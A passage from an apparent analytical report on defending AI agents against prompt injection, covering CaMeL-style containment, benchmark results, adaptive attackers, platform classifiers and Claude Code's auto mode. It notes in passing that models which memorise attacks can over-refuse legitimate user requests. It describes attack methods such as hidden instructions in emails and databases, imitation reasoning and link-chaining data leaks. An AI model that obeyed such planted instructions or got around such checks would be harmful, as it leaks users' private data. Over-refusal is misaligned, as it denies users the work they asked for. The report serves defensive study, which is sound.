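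Garby and colleagues also found errors in how CaMeL tracks secrets. Suppose a program marks a customer as rich, then removes the mark only if the account balance is low. If the balance is high, the program skips the removal, and CaMeL never labels the mark as secret. Anyone who sees the mark can then infer that the balance isn't low. An attacker would have trouble getting the planning model to write such a program, because the model doesn't see untrusted data. The error matters more to anyone who wants a guarantee that secrets won't leak.

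A larger gap opens when several agents work together. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, built a system in which one agent read a database of job applicants, a second coordinated the work and a third sent messages. All three used CaMeL with no policies beyond the fixed plan. The user asked the system to summarize the applicants and send the summary to Julie on Slack. An instruction hidden in the database did not affect the first two agents, which treated it as data. But the coordinating agent put the summary into its request to the third agent, which treated the whole request as coming from its user. The third agent's planning model read the hidden instruction and added a step that emailed the applicants' details to an outside address.

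In this chained attack, every agent met its own security standard and the system still failed. The builder who connected the agents is the obvious party to fix this, since the makers of the separate agents might never know the agents were connected.

Agents that operate a computer through its screen are harder to contain, because the planning model has no access to the screen. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had this model write a program in advance, with a branch for each situation the agent might meet. These programs averaged 213 lines and 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and four branches for AgentDojo. The resulting agent kept up to 57 per cent of the performance of leading models, but an attacker could still influence which branch it took. For example, if the program had a step for closing cookie notices, a fake notice inside an advertisement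 could lead the agent to a malicious website. Policies are little help here, because a click has no fixed meaning that a rule could check.

### Later systems

Several groups have reduced these problems. Peters-Gill and colleagues, for example, gave agents two channels for talking to each other, one for trusted instructions and one for data that the receiving agent's planning model cannot read. In their tests, 12.9 per cent of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2 per cent with CaMeL on each agent and none with the two channels. Using the two channels reduced the number of tasks completed, but only modestly for the strongest models.

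*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) checks the whole program before any tool runs. CaMeL's policies examine one action at a time, so they cannot easily express a rule such as "every incident ticket must eventually be closed". CaMeLoT translates the program into a map of its possible paths and searches for one that breaks a rule. It sends any it finds back to the planning model, which can repair the program. Checking in advance avoids stopping a long task halfway through, but because the map is approximate, the check may reject some safe programs.

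Randori comes closest to combining security with usefulness. Garby and colleagues wrote its interpreter in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and proved that its labels follow data correctly through any program, including code written by a model. Randori first runs each task in a simulated environment, where it can correct mistakes without touching real accounts. Its planning model can also mark specific untrusted data as trusted in advance, for instance when the user has asked to pay the bill in a file.

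That permission explains much of Randori's better score. Using the Qwen3.7-plus model, Randori completed 36 of 48 tasks with the permission and 30 without it. The permission also explains the only two attacks that succeeded in 1,296 runs across three models. Both replaced the contents of a file that the user had asked the agent to obey. No method of tracking data can distinguish a genuine bill from a forged one if the user has authorised payment of whatever the file contains.

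### Whether a contained agent is still useful

People buy agents to handle work they have not planned in detail, so restricting an agent to a fixed plan can defeat the purpose. A coding agent, for example, has to read unfamiliar documentation and change its approach when a test fails. If vendors can make models and monitors good enough, such restrictions may seem unnecessary.

Claude Code provides evidence on both sides. In August 2026, Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for most of its plans. In this mode, a classifier decides which of the agent's actions to allow, with far fewer interruptions for the user. A company commissioned by Anthropic made 720 injection attempts against three models in auto mode, and none succeeded. That result is impressive, but a true success rate of 0.4 per cent could plausibly produce it, even if all the attempts were independent.

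Later that month, Rehberger reported an attack on auto mode that worked 80 per cent of the time. It led Claude Code to download an archive and run code that loaded a malicious file from that archive. In a few runs Claude detected the problem and tried to stop the malicious program, but auto mode blocked the command. One commenter pointed out that this was not strictly a prompt injection, because the model never followed hidden instructions. A sandbox would still have limited the damage, because it does not depend on recognising the type of attack.

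Sandboxes also reduce an agent's usefulness less than fixed plans do. A coding agent can change course freely in a sandbox that contains only the project's code and test data, provided it cannot reach the company's credentials or send data to arbitrary addresses. It might still write harmful code, so someone has to check the code before the company uses it.

For the email assistant, the builder could separate reading from sending. One session would summarise strangers' mail and have no other tools. A second would send messages using only what the manager had typed and the firm's own address book. The manager could no longer ask for both in one sentence and would sometimes have to copy an address by hand. That seems a minor inconvenience if it protects tenants' bank details. But a competitor could sell the more convenient version while the tenants bore the extra risk.

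## Whether vendors can train models to resist injection

Separating reading from sending would be unnecessary if the email assistant's model reliably ignored instructions in strangers' mail. Only the vendor can train a hosted model to do that, and vendors have quickly made their models more resistant. In 2026 tests, the most resistant models obeyed a hidden instruction in well under 1 per cent of single attempts. But in September, an attacker program that had trained for longer succeeded against one of the same models in nine attempts out of ten.

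### How vendors train for resistance

Training a model only to predict text doesn't teach it to rank the builder's words above a stranger's. Vendors add this ranking, called the instruction hierarchy, through further training. Ye and colleagues trace the idea to a 2024 proposal by Wallace and colleagues. The vendor writes practice conversations in which text from different roles conflicts. In one, the builder might use the system prompt to request summaries of mail, while a message in the mailbox contains an instruction to forward something. Training then makes the model more likely to just summarize the message and less likely to forward anything. Other conversations need to contain harmless requests, such as a user asking for the summary in French, or the model would learn to ignore everyone except the builder.

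A model can pass these exercises without learning what the vendor intended. Ye and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which models trained to separate roles had learned to rely on a passage's position in the prompt. Using their own probe, the classifier that reads a model's internal states, they also found that a passage registered less as system text the further it was from the start of the prompt. Adding more system markers did not change this. A builder who puts the rule against forwarding mail at the end of a long system prompt may therefore get less protection than one who puts it first.

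Models soon learn to resist practice attacks that people write by hand, so vendors also train against simulated attackers. These are programs, often language models themselves, that write an injection, observe the result and try again. OpenAI's GPT-Red is one example. In mathematical terms, the vendor is looking for the model settings θ that achieve

min over θ of E_t [ max over a of L(θ, t, a) ]

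where t is a task, a is an attack, L measures how badly the model behaves, and E_t is the average over tasks. The inner maximum is the worst attack anyone could write. Since no program can search every possible text, the vendor has to use the worst attack its simulated attacker can find. The trained model then resists that attacker and others like it, but a better attacker may still find something that works.

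Spotlighting marks untrusted text so that the model can recognise it throughout the prompt. A harness might enclose a contractor's quotation in random characters, replace every space in it with an unusual symbol, or encode the whole text in a simple way. The system prompt explains what the marking means. A builder can do this with a hosted model, though the vendor could make it more effective by training the model to respect the marking. Encoding the text gives the clearest signal, but a weaker model may not read it reliably.

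An attacker who can imitate the marking can defeat it. Ye and colleagues wrapped one malicious command in 212 different templates and measured how strongly a model's internal states registered the command as user text. Only 24 per cent of the templates explicitly stated that the text came from the user, but these made up the entire 5 per cent that registered most strongly. Markings made of random characters chosen afresh for each request are much harder to imitate. Even so, the model has only a learned tendency to treat the marked text as data.

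### What the Gray Swan benchmark measures

Results from a year ago were poor. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, a single strong attack got through Claude Opus 4.5 in 4.7 per cent of attempts. The rate rose to 33.6 per cent with ten attempts and 63 per cent with 100, while rates for competing models reached 92 per cent. In February 2026, single attempts succeeded against Opus 4.6 in 17.8 per cent of cases when it operated a computer through its graphical interface without safeguards, VentureBeat reported. The rate rose to 78.6 per cent within 200 attempts.

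By the summer, Anthropic had retired an older benchmark because its models scored too close to the maximum to be told apart. It replaced it with the Indirect Prompt Injection benchmark, which Gray Swan built with the UK's AI Security Institute, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and several model developers. In a public competition, people tried to hijack leading models during coding, computer-use and tool-use tasks and make them do harm that would be hard to undo, such as leaking private data, destroying files or moving money. The benchmark used 1,130 of these attacks, spanning 28 scenarios and chosen because they worked on many models.

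Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, reports that these attacks succeeded against the model 0.2 per cent of the time on a single attempt and 2.0 per cent of the time within 15 attempts. The rate within 15 attempts was 5.5 per cent for Opus 5's predecessor, Opus 4.8, 16.5 per cent for Muse Spark, the most resistant model from another vendor, and 20.0 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The less capable GPT-5.6 models, Terra and Luna, had rates of 30.4 and 43.9 per cent.

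Anthropic tested its own models without extra safeguards, but it tested the public versions of its competitors' models, which may have had some. That difference would favour the competitors, so it can't explain Claude's lead. The selection of attacks matters more, because attacks work best on the models they were written for, and Anthropic now reports results only for models that the competition's entrants did not target. The benchmark therefore measures resistance to attacks written for other models, which are easier to resist than attacks written for the model being tested.

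Gray Swan updates the benchmark as attackers find new methods. By September it had 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks, and the rates for Opus 5 had risen to 0.4 per cent for one attempt and 4.8 per cent within 15, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1. Anthropic had also left its general misuse filters on this time, but it found that these did not make its Fable models more vulnerable on this benchmark. The new attacks are therefore the likelier reason that the measured risk more than doubled. Fable 5.1 had rates of 0.1 and 1.0 per cent. Gemini 3.7 Flash was the best of the other vendors' models in that comparison, at 9.2 per cent within 15 attempts, and most of the rest were between 24 and 53 per cent.

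Newer models have continued the trend. OpenAI reports an attack success rate of 8.5 per cent for GPT-6 Astra within 15 attempts on a Gray Swan set of similar size, less than half of GPT-5.6 Sol's rate in July. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that it did at least as well as Opus 5 on every injection test in the document.

### From one attempt to fifteen

If each attempt had the same chance p of success, and one result told the attacker nothing about the next, the chance of at least one success in k attempts would be

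1 − (1 − p)^k

For Opus 5 in July, p was 0.002 and k was 15, which gives 1 − 0.998^15, or about 3.0 per cent, but the measured figure was 2.0 per cent. Rounding in p does not explain the gap, because even 0.15 per cent, the smallest rate that rounds to 0.2, would give 2.2 per cent. Other models show the same pattern.

| Model | Success in one attempt | Number of attempts | Expected if independent | Measured |
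|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 (older test) | 4.7% | 10 | 38.2% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5 (older test) | 4.7% | 100 | 99.2% | 63% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 37.6% | 20.0% |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 15 | 7.2% | 5.5% |
| Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |

The measured rates are lower because some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. Suppose 27 of the 28 scenarios were safe and attacks on the remaining one worked 5.6 per cent of the time. The average for a single attempt would still be 0.2 per cent. With 15 attempts, an attacker would have a 58 per cent chance of succeeding in the weak scenario and none elsewhere, for an average of 2.1 per cent. The real weaknesses were probably less concentrated, but extra attempts are still wasted on the safe scenarios.

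The average of 2.0 per cent offers a builder limited reassurance, because it could combine many products that face almost no risk with a few that face a great deal, and the builder doesn't know which kind it has made.

For Fable 5.1, the gap between the measured attack success rate and the rate expected from independent attempts nearly disappears. Its 0.1 per cent success rate per attempt was rounded from five successes in 7,124 attempts, or 0.07 per cent. At that rate, 15 independent attempts would have a 1.0 per cent chance of at least one success, which is what Gray Swan measured. Five successes are too few to establish whether the model's weaknesses are spread evenly.

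### What a small rate means for a large service

If one web page in 100,000 contains an injection, roughly the rate in the web scan that Damianakis and Psounis cite, a service that reads ten million pages a day would process 100 pages with injections daily. If 0.2 per cent of those attacks succeeded, there would be one successful attack every five days, or 73 a year. Most of those pages probably contain weaker attacks than the ones Gray Swan selected, so the true number could be much lower.

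Email is more dangerous because the attacker chooses how many copies to send. At the same 0.2 per cent success rate, a million copies of a hostile message would succeed 2,000 times on average. That average does not depend on whether the attempts are independent, but the spread around it does. Suppose one message in 500 works on every copy of an assistant and the other 499 never do. The average success rate is unchanged, but each mailing now succeeds against either every recipient or none.

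An attacker would then have a strong reason to test messages before sending any. If the email assistant is on sale to the public, the attacker can subscribe and send messages to their own mailbox until one works. The property-management firm would see only the message that succeeded. In that case the useful measure is the effort needed to find a working attack, and an average over attacks that somebody else wrote is a poor guide to that effort.

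### Results for different kinds of work

Anthropic's July tests also covered three settings in which attackers had more opportunity to prepare. Gray Swan's Shade program made 200 attempts in each of 40 coding scenarios and 14 computer-use scenarios. Professional attackers supplied the injections for the browser test, which had ten attempts in each of 129 environments. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded against each model without safeguards. All four models were "thinking", meaning they wrote out their reasoning before acting.

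| Model | Coding | Computer use | Browser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 7.03% | 7.14% | 31.5% |
| Mythos 5 | 0.45% | 0.82% | 29.7% |
| Opus 5 | 0.56% | 0.54% | 3.70% |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.31% | 2.25% | 0.93% |

Mythos 5 was among the most resistant models in two settings but only slightly more resistant than Opus 4.8 in the browser. A builder who chose it for a browser assistant because of its coding result would have made a serious mistake. Sonnet 5, a cheaper model, resisted injection better than Opus 5 in both coding and browsing.

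The share of successful attempts also does not measure how many tasks are open to attack. In coding, only 0.56 per cent of attempts on Opus 5 succeeded, but those successes were spread across 13 of the 40 scenarios. In computer use, every success came from one of the 14 scenarios.

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported that no attack succeeded in any of the 129 browser environments, but only with auto mode, which adds separate software checks around the model. Without auto mode, attacks on Opus 5 succeeded in 11 environments. The result with auto mode is therefore evidence that the model and the checks together resist injection, but little evidence about the effect of training. With only 129 environments tested, it is also consistent with attacks succeeding in about 2 per cent of similar ones.

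The browser test became less demanding as models changed because its attacks stayed the same. September's version, which had 110 environments, used attacks found by testing an older model, Opus 4.7. They succeeded in 2.64 per cent of attempts against Fable 5.1 without safeguards. Attackers who had developed their attacks against Fable 5.1 itself would probably have succeeded more often.

Smaller models can also be less resistant to injection, which matters because builders often use them for high-volume work such as sorting mail. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026) reports that Haiku 5.5 largely matched Anthropic's leading models against adaptive attackers in coding and computer use. On a Gray Swan benchmark, however, Haiku 5.5 was less resistant than Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, mostly when it operated a graphical interface.

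Opus 4.8 was less resistant to injection than its predecessor. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, Zvi Mowshowitz thought Anthropic had probably removed some of the relevant training to avoid making the model dishonest. If he is right, resistance to injection can conflict with a vendor's other goals for a model, and customers have no say in the choice.

### Mistakes and choices in vendors' own tests

Gray Swan found an error in its tests for Anthropic's earlier system cards. Runs labelled "without thinking" had used thinking because the default setting of Anthropic's API had changed. In July, Anthropic published a rate of 0.39 per cent for Opus 5 in computer use without thinking. The corrected figure in September was 3.57 per cent, about nine times as high. A builder who had turned off thinking to save money would have relied on the wrong figure for over a month.

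Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the correction and for reporting tests in which its models do badly, but few customers could have found the error themselves. The mistake shows how much a result depends on settings that a builder may change for unrelated reasons. Turning on thinking made Opus 4.8 more resistant in coding but much less resistant in the browser, where the attack success rate was 31.5 per cent with thinking and 17.8 per cent without.

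Changes to a benchmark can mislead customers too. A customer who compares Opus 5's 2.0 per cent in July with Fable 5.1's 1.0 per cent in September would underestimate the improvement, because the later test was harder and Opus 5 scored 4.8 per cent on it.

### When the attacker adapts

Fixed benchmarks are least informative about attackers who adapt to a defence. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr et al., 2025) showed that defences with excellent published results often failed once attackers adapted to them. Ye and colleagues cite it as finding that human attackers and automated methods both achieved success rates close to 100 per cent against models with near-perfect benchmark scores. Anthropic cites the same paper to explain why it no longer relies on fixed sets of attacks.

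Anthropic's September results are a good example. Gray Swan had built a stronger version of Shade by training it for longer and on more varied attacks. Like the old version, it had trained on the same 40 coding scenarios that it then attacked. These were its results without the additional software checks that look for injections:

| Model | Old Shade: attempts that succeeded | New Shade: attempts that succeeded | New Shade: scenarios breached |
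|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 2.68% | 90.93% | 40 of 40 |
| Fable 5 | 9.70% | 86.87% | 40 of 40 |
| Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 56.87% | 38 of 40 |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 19.47% | 36 of 40 |

Both columns show results for the same Opus 5 model. A builder relying on the old attacker's results would have expected fewer than three successes in 100 attempts, but the new attacker succeeded 91 times.

Anthropic describes the new test as highly permissive and does not expect real attackers to do so well, because they usually don't know the details of their target and repeated attempts make detection more likely. This is a fair objection for a private system inside a bank, but a weaker one for products on general sale, such as coding agents, because attackers can practise on their own accounts. But few criminals will have a program like Shade that has trained on the exact task they want to attack, so the 91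 per cent result is better understood as a reason to distrust the old figure than as a forecast.

The results for Fable 5.1 also include answers from the older Opus 4.8, which takes over when one of Anthropic's filters detects a possible cybersecurity request. Opus 4.8 answered about 64 per cent of requests in the new test, including every one in which an attack succeeded. No attack succeeded in the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself.

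That is the best result for a model alone in any of these tests, but the comparison was not fair. The filter chose which requests went to Opus 4.8, and it may well have diverted the most aggressive attacks, leaving Fable 5.1 with easier ones. To find out, Anthropic would need to run every attack on Fable 5.1 with the diversion switched off, but its security rules for outside testing now require the filters to stay on.

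Customers may choose a resistant model and receive answers from a less resistant one, because a safeguard against misusing the model for hacking sends some requests elsewhere. Anthropic says it is working on how its filters interact. Its current Fable 5.2 still sends blocked cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), though the filters now block about 60 per cent fewer of them.

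### Recognising the attack or recognising its source

A model could ignore the hidden text in the contractor's quotation because it registers that the text came from an email and so carries no authority, which Ye and colleagues call role perception. Or it might have learned that requests to send bank details to strangers are usually attacks, which they call attack memorisation. Memorisation fails when an attacker finds an unfamiliar request or wording, whereas role perception would still work.

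To separate the two, they designed an attack that imitates the style of a model's private reasoning. They tested it on six OpenAI models from 2025, including three versions of GPT-5. In one experiment, an agent with access to a secret file had to summarise a web page containing a hidden instruction to upload the file. The hidden instruction alone worked in at most 2 per cent of attempts on five of the models and 26 per cent on the sixth. When the page also contained imitation reasoning, success rates rose to between 56 and 70 per cent.

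The imitation reasoning did not have to make sense. In a separate test with harmful requests typed into a chat, it worked 60 per cent of the time with an absurd justification and 63 per cent with a plausible one. But when Ye and colleagues had another model rewrite the text to remove its characteristic style but keep the argument, the average success rate fell from 61 to 10 per cent, because the style had given the text its authority. These were direct attempts to obtain forbidden content, closer to jailbreaks than to indirect injection, so the 10 per cent is not an estimate of how well a restyling filter would protect an email assistant.

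Further measurements link the finding to ordinary injections. In four open-weight models, text written like a user's message registered as user text with 76 to 88 per cent probability, even when the markers labelled it as tool output. Ye and colleagues conclude that current models resist injection mainly by memorising attacks.

The conclusion fits the Shade results, where more varied attacks defeated models that had seemed almost safe. It is less certain for the newest models, because the probes covered only four models of 20 to 120 billion parameters and none of the attacks ran against a 2026 model. Fable 5.1 might have learned to perceive roles better, or it might have memorised a much larger collection of attacks. Its success rates alone are not enough to tell which.

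Memorisation also makes a model less useful. A model that has learned to distrust every request to upload a file will sometimes refuse its own user. The email assistant, for example, could refuse to send a tenant's bank details to the firm's accountant even though the lettings manager asked it to. Vendors that publish only attack success rates don't show how often this happens.

### Evidence that would show training is enough

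The acceptable attack success rate depends on the product. Suppose the property-management firm receives 1,000 hostile emails a year and each successful one costs its tenants £50,000. At Fable 5.1's benchmark rate of 0.07 per cent, the expected loss is £35,000 a year. Reducing that to £1,000 would require a rate of one in 50,000. If n independent attempts all fail, the true rate is below 3/n with about 95 per cent confidence. To show a rate of one in 50,000, the vendor would need around 150,000 attempts without a success, far more than in any of the tests above. If the assistant could only write summaries, a successful email might cost £100, and the benchmark rate would be acceptable.

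The testers would have to develop their attacks against the current model, in the settings that customers use, and keep increasing their effort. Even a large number of attempts would not be enough if they all resembled attacks from the model's training. The important result would be how the success rate changed as the effort increased. If ten times as much attacker training raised it from 0.01 to 0.02 per cent, a builder could have some confidence in the model. A rise like the one in Opus 5's results would rule that out, however low the initial rate was.

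Vendors could also check why an attack fails. They have the access to model internals that role probes require, so they could measure whether text in an email still registers as a user's command when an attacker changes its style. If training had taught the model to identify where text comes from, restyling would make little difference, and the model would resist kinds of attack that the vendor had deliberately excluded from training. It should also keep following legitimate instructions, including a request to follow a project's setup guide.

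Outside testers would need to repeat the work for every new version and for the smaller models that builders use. They would also need to report the thinking setting, the number of attempts and which model answered. OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, as The Decoder noted, so even a vendor that passed all these tests would have shown only that successful attacks were rare and hard to find. That could justify letting the email assistant answer routine enquiries without approval, but not letting it release tenants' deposits.

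## Whether the hosting platform can block attacks for everyone

The company that hosts a model can check text before the model processes it and the output before it takes effect. If those checks worked well, they could protect thousands of products at once, including those whose builders have no security staff. Most platforms offer some checks, but customers often have to switch them on, and the checks depend on information only the customer has.

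### Classifiers on the hosting platform

A platform can run a classifier on the user's request, the model's answer and, for agents, each tool call and its result. In the email example, the tool result matters most because it contains the contractor's hostile quotation.

AWS includes a prompt attack classifier in Bedrock Guardrails. According to AWS's *Detect prompt attacks with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, the customer creates a guardrail, sets its strength, and chooses whether it blocks a suspected attack or only reports it. In two of Bedrock's calls for running a model, the customer must also tag the text to be checked. According to AWS's *Apply tags to user input to filter content*, these calls skip the prompt attack filter if there are no tags, and the other guardrail filters then check the whole prompt.

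The tags exist because a builder's instructions can look like an attack. "You are a banking assistant" has the same form as a user's attempt to give the model a new role, and only the builder knows who wrote which. But AWS describes prompt injection as something a user types, and its example tags only the user's message. AWS also tells customers they can leave search results and conversation history out of the check. A software company that copied the example would check the lettings manager's harmless request but not the quotation.

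Microsoft's Prompt Shields suit indirect injection better. They include a check for "document attacks", meaning instructions hidden in emails, web pages and other outside content. The check can run on tool results as well as user input, and customers enable it when they configure a model or agent. Microsoft assigns every model a default guardrail but lists Prompt Shields as optional in its guide to formatting prompts. Customers also choose where each check runs, so a check that covers only user input would miss an attack in an email fetched by a connector.

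Prompt Shields can also apply spotlighting by encoding outside documents. In 2025, Microsoft left this off by default and did not charge for it directly, but the encoding lengthens the prompt, and customers pay for the extra tokens.

Attackers can also encode their text. AWS doesn't decode every encoding, because this would take too much computing power and flag harmless product codes. Guardrails checks the model's answer instead. That makes sense when the answer would be harmful, such as instructions for making a weapon, but it can miss a tool call that forwards a tenant's message, because this looks like ordinary office work.

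### Tool directories and network rules

Some platforms offer directories of tools they have vetted. The Frontier Model Forum notes that users and businesses can usually still add their own, and suggests testing those in a sandbox before giving them real data. Vetting can catch a tool that steals mail, but it does little to prevent attacks in which a legitimate tool passes the model an email containing malicious instructions.

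Network rules limit where data can go, whatever the model has read. One such rule stops agents from automatically opening web addresses that aren't already in a public index. An address that an attacker has just built from a tenant's bank details wouldn't be in that index.

OpenAI launched Lockdown Mode, an optional setting, in February 2026 for ChatGPT plans used by large organisations, schools and hospitals, and extended it to personal accounts in June. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) explains that the setting limits web browsing to stored copies of pages, so no live request leaves OpenAI's network. It also turns off agent mode, deep research and file downloads. These limits are deterministic, so no wording on a hostile page can change them.

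OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode* warns that hidden instructions in an uploaded file can still cause a wrong answer, so a summary of the contractor's quotation could contain a false account number.

Connected apps leave another gap because Lockdown Mode does not automatically disable every app in workspaces that an organisation manages. Administrators decide what each app may do, and OpenAI advises them to let an app make changes only if they are sure an attacker could not see the result. This would rule out sending email to outside addresses. Lockdown Mode also does not affect the network access of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

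Anthropic's web fetch tool lets Claude open only web addresses already in the conversation. This restriction comes with the tool at no extra charge, and Willison (2025) described it as part of the tool's design at launch in September 2025.

Ayush Paul's attack, which got around the rule by leading Claude from link to link, became public in July 2026. Willison (2026) reports that it revealed the user's name, home city and employer, and that Paul's site showed the hostile page only to visitors that identified themselves as Claude. A person checking the site would have seen nothing wrong. Anthropic paid no bounty, saying it had already found the problem.

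Anthropic's fix, which stopped Claude from following links on fetched pages, covered its own chat product. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Web fetch 工具*, the Chinese edition of its developer documentation, still listed links from earlier fetches as allowed by default. Builders can switch them off if they know about the setting. Addresses returned by the builder's own tools are also allowed by default. If the software company runs its mail connector as one of its own tools and adds web fetch, Claude is allowed to open any link in the contractor's email.

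An earlier edition, Anthropic's *Web fetch tool*, warned of "residual risk" and suggested limiting the number of fetches or allowing only known websites. A limit on fetches reduces a leak of this kind without closing it. If each page offers n links and Claude makes k fetches, the sequence can carry any of

n^k

different messages. With 26 links and five fetches, that is nearly 12 million, enough for any five-letter surname. A list of approved websites would stop the leak entirely, as long as the attacker controlled none of them, but only the customer knows which sites belong on it.

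### What auto mode adds to Claude Code

Claude Code's auto mode, where a classifier approves or blocks the agent's actions, is a probabilistic control. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes two checks. A probe scans the web pages, files and tool results that Claude reads, and adds a warning to the prompt if something looks like an injection. The classifier then examines each tool call and blocks actions that are destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own environment. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

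To compare auto mode with human approval, a research company gave 1,053 paid testers coding work in a test environment. Partway through, it replaced one approval request with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. Auto mode would have blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent. Testers refused about 17 per cent of dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

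The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users. Still, real users approve 97 per cent of Claude Code's permission requests. They reject 39 per cent of its plans, which suggests that people pay more attention to occasional large decisions than to frequent small ones. An email assistant that asked for approval only before writing to a new address might therefore get better answers than one that asked before every message.

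The study covered dangerous commands in general. Trajectory Labs ran the commissioned injection test, repeating 72 scenarios ten times each, and all 720 attempts failed. But even without auto mode, attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09 per cent of the time on average, or less than once in 720 attempts. The test therefore mostly measured the models' own resistance, because auto mode had almost nothing left to block.

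The Codex results are more informative about the value of a second check. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03 per cent of the time (137 successes) when Codex had full access and 5.83 per cent of the time (42 successes) when an automatic reviewer checked its actions. The reviewer therefore seems to have stopped about two-thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. OpenAI has since updated the reviewer.

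Attacks written to defeat auto mode succeed more often. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions, and the classifier missed 12 per cent of the attacks. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, the miss rate fell to 7 per cent. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent evaluation, used tasks in which the user's aim was clear but the permitted scope was not. It found a miss rate well above the 17 per cent that Anthropic had reported for real traffic, largely because auto mode did not monitor edits to files. The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code* reports that an independent researcher later found a way around auto mode.

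Willison accepted that auto mode is safer than asking people to approve every step, but wanted more independent confirmation that it resists prompt injection. That seems right, because there is strong evidence that auto mode outperforms a tired human reviewer but much weaker evidence that it stops a determined attacker.

### Combining two layers

In the study of paid testers, auto mode missed 11.0 per cent of the dangerous commands and humans missed 86.4 per cent. Anthropic's figures imply that 110 commands got past both, compared with the estimate of about 100 (9.5 per cent) from multiplying the two failure rates.

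| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Auto mode allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Testers refused 14.6 per cent of the commands that auto mode blocked, but only 5.2 per cent of those it allowed. They were therefore least useful where auto mode needed help. The correct calculation is

P(both miss) = P(A misses) × P(B misses, given that A missed)

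which gives 11.0 per cent × 94.8 per cent, or 10.4 per cent. Multiplying the two overall failure rates gives the same answer only if B misses just as often when A has missed, which is what it means for the layers to fail independently.

The error is small here because the testers missed most commands anyway. It can be much larger when both layers work well. Suppose an attacker sends 1,000 hostile emails, 900 with a plain request and 100 with the request disguised as a puzzle. The platform's classifier and the model both often fail on the puzzles.

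| | 900 plain emails | 100 disguised emails | All 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier misses | 9 | 91 | 100 (10%) |
| Model would obey | 9 | 11 | 20 (2%) |
| Both fail, on average | 0.1 | 10 | 10 (1%) |

Multiplying 10 per cent by 2 per cent predicts two successful attacks, but the true average is ten. Within each group the two layers fail independently, so the whole difference arises because disguised emails are harder for both layers to catch. An attacker who discovered this would send only disguised emails, and about one in ten would succeed.

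According to Red Hat, this pattern is to be expected because filters have to be fast, so they usually run on smaller models than the one they protect. A small model may fail to decode an instruction hidden in a puzzle, which the larger model can decode and then follow. A filter as capable as the main model would miss fewer attacks, but it would slow every request and use more tokens.

A second layer helps more if it is of a different kind. If the property-management firm's mail server refuses to send the assistant's messages to new addresses, the wording of the hostile email makes no difference. Microsoft (2025) uses both kinds in its own defences, combining detection by Prompt Shields with deterministic blocking and requests for the user's consent. Even then, the layers' failures may not be fully independent, since one careless administrator could misconfigure both.

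### False alarms, delay and privacy

Before the independent evaluation, Anthropic had reported that auto mode wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent of harmless actions. For a developer whose agent takes 250 actions a day, that is about one needless interruption a day.

The same false-alarm rate would be a serious problem for a platform that filtered everyone's mail. Suppose it checks ten million emails a day, one in 100,000 is hostile, and the classifier catches 90 per cent of those. It would block 90 attacks and 40,000 harmless messages, or more than 400 false alarms for each attack blocked. One of those harmless messages might be a quotation that the lettings manager needed. The ratio would improve if attackers targeted email more heavily than this, as they may, but a filter that works well in a test with many attacks can still produce mostly false alarms in ordinary use, where attacks are rarer.

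The number of actions a filter blocks does not show how well it works. Anthropic reports that auto mode blocked at least one action in about 10 per cent of sessions at Gusto, a payroll company, and treats this as evidence that the classifier is useful. Some of those blocks may have stopped serious mistakes, while others may have been false alarms.

Checks also take time. Microsoft estimates that each point where a guardrail runs adds 50 to 100 milliseconds. An agent that makes 40 tool calls, with a check on each call and each result, would take four to eight seconds longer. The delay hardly matters for an overnight coding job, but it would annoy someone waiting for a reply.

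A platform-wide classifier also has to read every customer's text. It can discard the text immediately, but the platform needs examples of missed attacks to improve the classifier. When Anthropic analyzed real Claude Code sessions, it used only accounts that had agreed to let it use their data. Firms with very sensitive mail are probably the least likely to agree, so a classifier may be least well tested on the traffic that most needs protection. The Frontier Model Forum lists monitoring that preserves privacy as an open research problem.

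More information about the customer can make a classifier more accurate. Anthropic strengthened auto mode against Apollo's attacks mainly by giving the classifier more context about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository was public. A code upload that would be routine in a company's private repository may be a leak if the repository is public.

Anthropic could supply this context because it also makes Claude Code's harness, whereas Bedrock has only what its customers send. The software company could give its hosting platform a list of the property-management firm's usual correspondents, so that a classifier could treat any other recipient as suspicious. But the software company can enforce that list directly in its own harness, without a classifier.

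### Who carries the risk when a safeguard is off

The defences differ in who has to act before they protect anyone.

| Defence | Who switches it on | Who pays | On by default? |
|---|---|---|---|
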